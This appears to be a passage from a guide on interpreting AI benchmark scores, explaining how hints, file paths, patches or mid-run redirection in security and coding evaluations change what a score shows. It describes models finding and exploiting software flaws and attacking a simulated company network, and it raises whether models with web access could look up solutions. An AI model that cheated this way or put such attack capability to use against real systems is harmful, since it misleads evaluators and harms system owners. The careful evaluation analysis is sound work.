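A CyberGym score quoted without a level usually comes from level 1, where the agent is given a description of the flaw. Reporting such a score as "GPT-4.1 found 9.4% of the flaws" implies that the model did the whole search itself, when the description had already narrowed it. "GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of known flaws from a short description" is barely longer, and it includes the condition even if the sentence is quoted alone.

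Labels in summary tables are just as easy to misquote. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists a benchmark called SEC-bench Pro under "Vulnerability Discovery" and adds that models work "from limited information". Several pages later, OpenAI explains that the agent gets the paths of the relevant source files, the broad type of flaw and the kind of error to expect. It doesn't get the patch, the crash trace, the detailed report or an input that triggers the flaw. This description is good because it lists both what the agent has and what it lacks. But someone who quotes only the label will credit the model with finding the right files in a large JavaScript engine.

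The same card covers security tests with very different amounts of help:

| Test | What the agent knows about the flaw | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | A short description, the patch, and the program before and after the correction | Build more and more powerful attacks from the flaw |
| ExploitGym (869 flaws) | A description and an input that already triggers the flaw | Turn the flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's code |
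| SEC-bench Pro (183 flaws) | The relevant source files, the broad type of flaw and the expected error | Find the flaw and write an input that triggers it |
| CVE-Bench (34 tasks) | Nothing beyond a general description of the goal | Find the flaw and exploit it from outside, without the source code |

A high score on ExploitGym would be evidence that a model can write attacks, but not that it can find flaws. A low score on CVE-Bench could come from weakness in either skill. A news report that described all four as tests of "hacking ability" would hide this difference.

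The data in SWE-bench Verified includes possible hints. Its items are bug reports from GitHub, and programmers often discuss the cause of a bug in the comments below the report. SWE-bench stores these comments in a separate field, `hints_text`, so an evaluator can leave them out, and should call the score hinted if they are included. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI states that models get "just a code repository and issue description", but only in an overview table. In the passage about the benchmark itself, OpenAI explains the number of attempts and says that the model can't see the tests, so someone who read only that passage might wrongly conclude that OpenAI didn't disclose whether models saw the comments.

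### Saying that there were no hints

An evaluator can also state directly that the system had no hints. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, does this for FrontierCyber, its benchmark in which models try to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Irregular says the model isn't told where to look or how to attack.

A low score without hints can be more worrying than a high score with them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, a difference that could be chance. Sol's success rate of about 10% is much lower than the scores models get on easier tests, but its 19 successes are evidence that it can do the whole job, from finding a flaw nobody had reported to exploiting it. One of the flaws let users of a widely used database change and delete data that they had permission only to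 read.

Information that looks trivial can be a large hint, as one of OpenAI's biology tests shows. GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict which of five candidates really bind as proteins, and OpenAI didn't tell it that there was always exactly one. It scored 7.6% within four attempts, and OpenAI had set 30% as the level that would suggest a real change in ability. If the prompt had said that exactly one candidate binds, a model could have guessed at random and been right a fifth of the time, or 59% of the time within four attempts.

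A statement about hints may cover only some of an evaluation's items. OpenAI's newer self-improvement tests include 41 real bugs from its research experiments and 6 tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour that researchers found in earlier experiments. On those 6, the model works "without being prompted about what to look for". OpenAI makes no such statement about the 41 bugs, so it may not apply to them.

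Help given during a run is easy to overlook. In VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended security test, GPT-5.6 Sol searched widely used software for flaws over several days, in campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time". This sounds like Tao's team leader stepping in when a student is on the wrong track. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage whether people or software did the redirecting, or what they knew about the targets.

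GPT-5.6 Sol didn't produce a complete working attack, and OpenAI uses the result as evidence that the model falls short of the company's highest risk level. If anything, the redirection strengthens that evidence, because the model failed even with help. If it had succeeded, the missing information would be a serious gap, because readers couldn't tell how much of the success was the model's own. Missing information about help therefore matters most when the claim is that a system can do something.

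### What to do when a report doesn't mention hints

A report that doesn't mention hints may describe an evaluation that had none. Before deciding that the evaluator left something out, readers should look through the whole document, including its overview tables, footnotes and appendices. The most useful places are usually these:

- **The full prompts.** Compare the prompts for two or three items. Anything that changes from item to item, apart from the task itself, may be a hint.
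- **The code and data files.** Look for fields with names such as "hints", "subtasks" or "description", then check whether the code puts them into the prompt.
- **The benchmark's original paper.** If the benchmark has several levels of help, find out which one people normally use. The report may still have used another.
- **Earlier versions of the report.** Huang and Yang's fourth version includes a note on what changed from version to version, but many authors don't write one.
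- **Transcripts of runs.** These can reveal messages that a person or program sent to the system partway through.

The words "guided", "assisted", "supervised" and "one-day" are worth searching for, because evaluators often describe hints without using the word.

If the documents don't settle the matter, readers can write to the authors and ask whether the system received any text about a particular item besides the task statement. This is a better first question than "Did you use hints?", because the authors may think of their hints as context or general advice. If the system did receive such text, the disclosure list in the previous section gives the follow-up questions. Readers should also ask whether anyone, or any program with access to the solution, intervened during a run, and whether the system could look up solutions.

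In the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI acknowledges that models with web access could find hints or solutions online for SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs. OpenAI reports that it inspected runs by hand and found that its models didn't search for them. A reader could still ask how many runs it inspected.

If an evaluation doesn't disclose whether it gave hints, readers should make the narrowest claim that would be true either way. For a score of 60% on a set of programming tasks, that might be "The system solved 60% of these tasks with the prompts, tools and attempts that the evaluator chose." Readers shouldn't say that the system solved them "by itself". They also shouldn't compare the score with that of people or another system unless they know that both had the same information.

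If a published evaluation concludes that a system *can't* do something, the system may have failed because it lacked information that a real user would have had. The narrowest claim is that it failed under the conditions of the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute concluded the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access to the network and someone directed it to attack. The institute added that its simulated networks are smaller and simpler than real ones.
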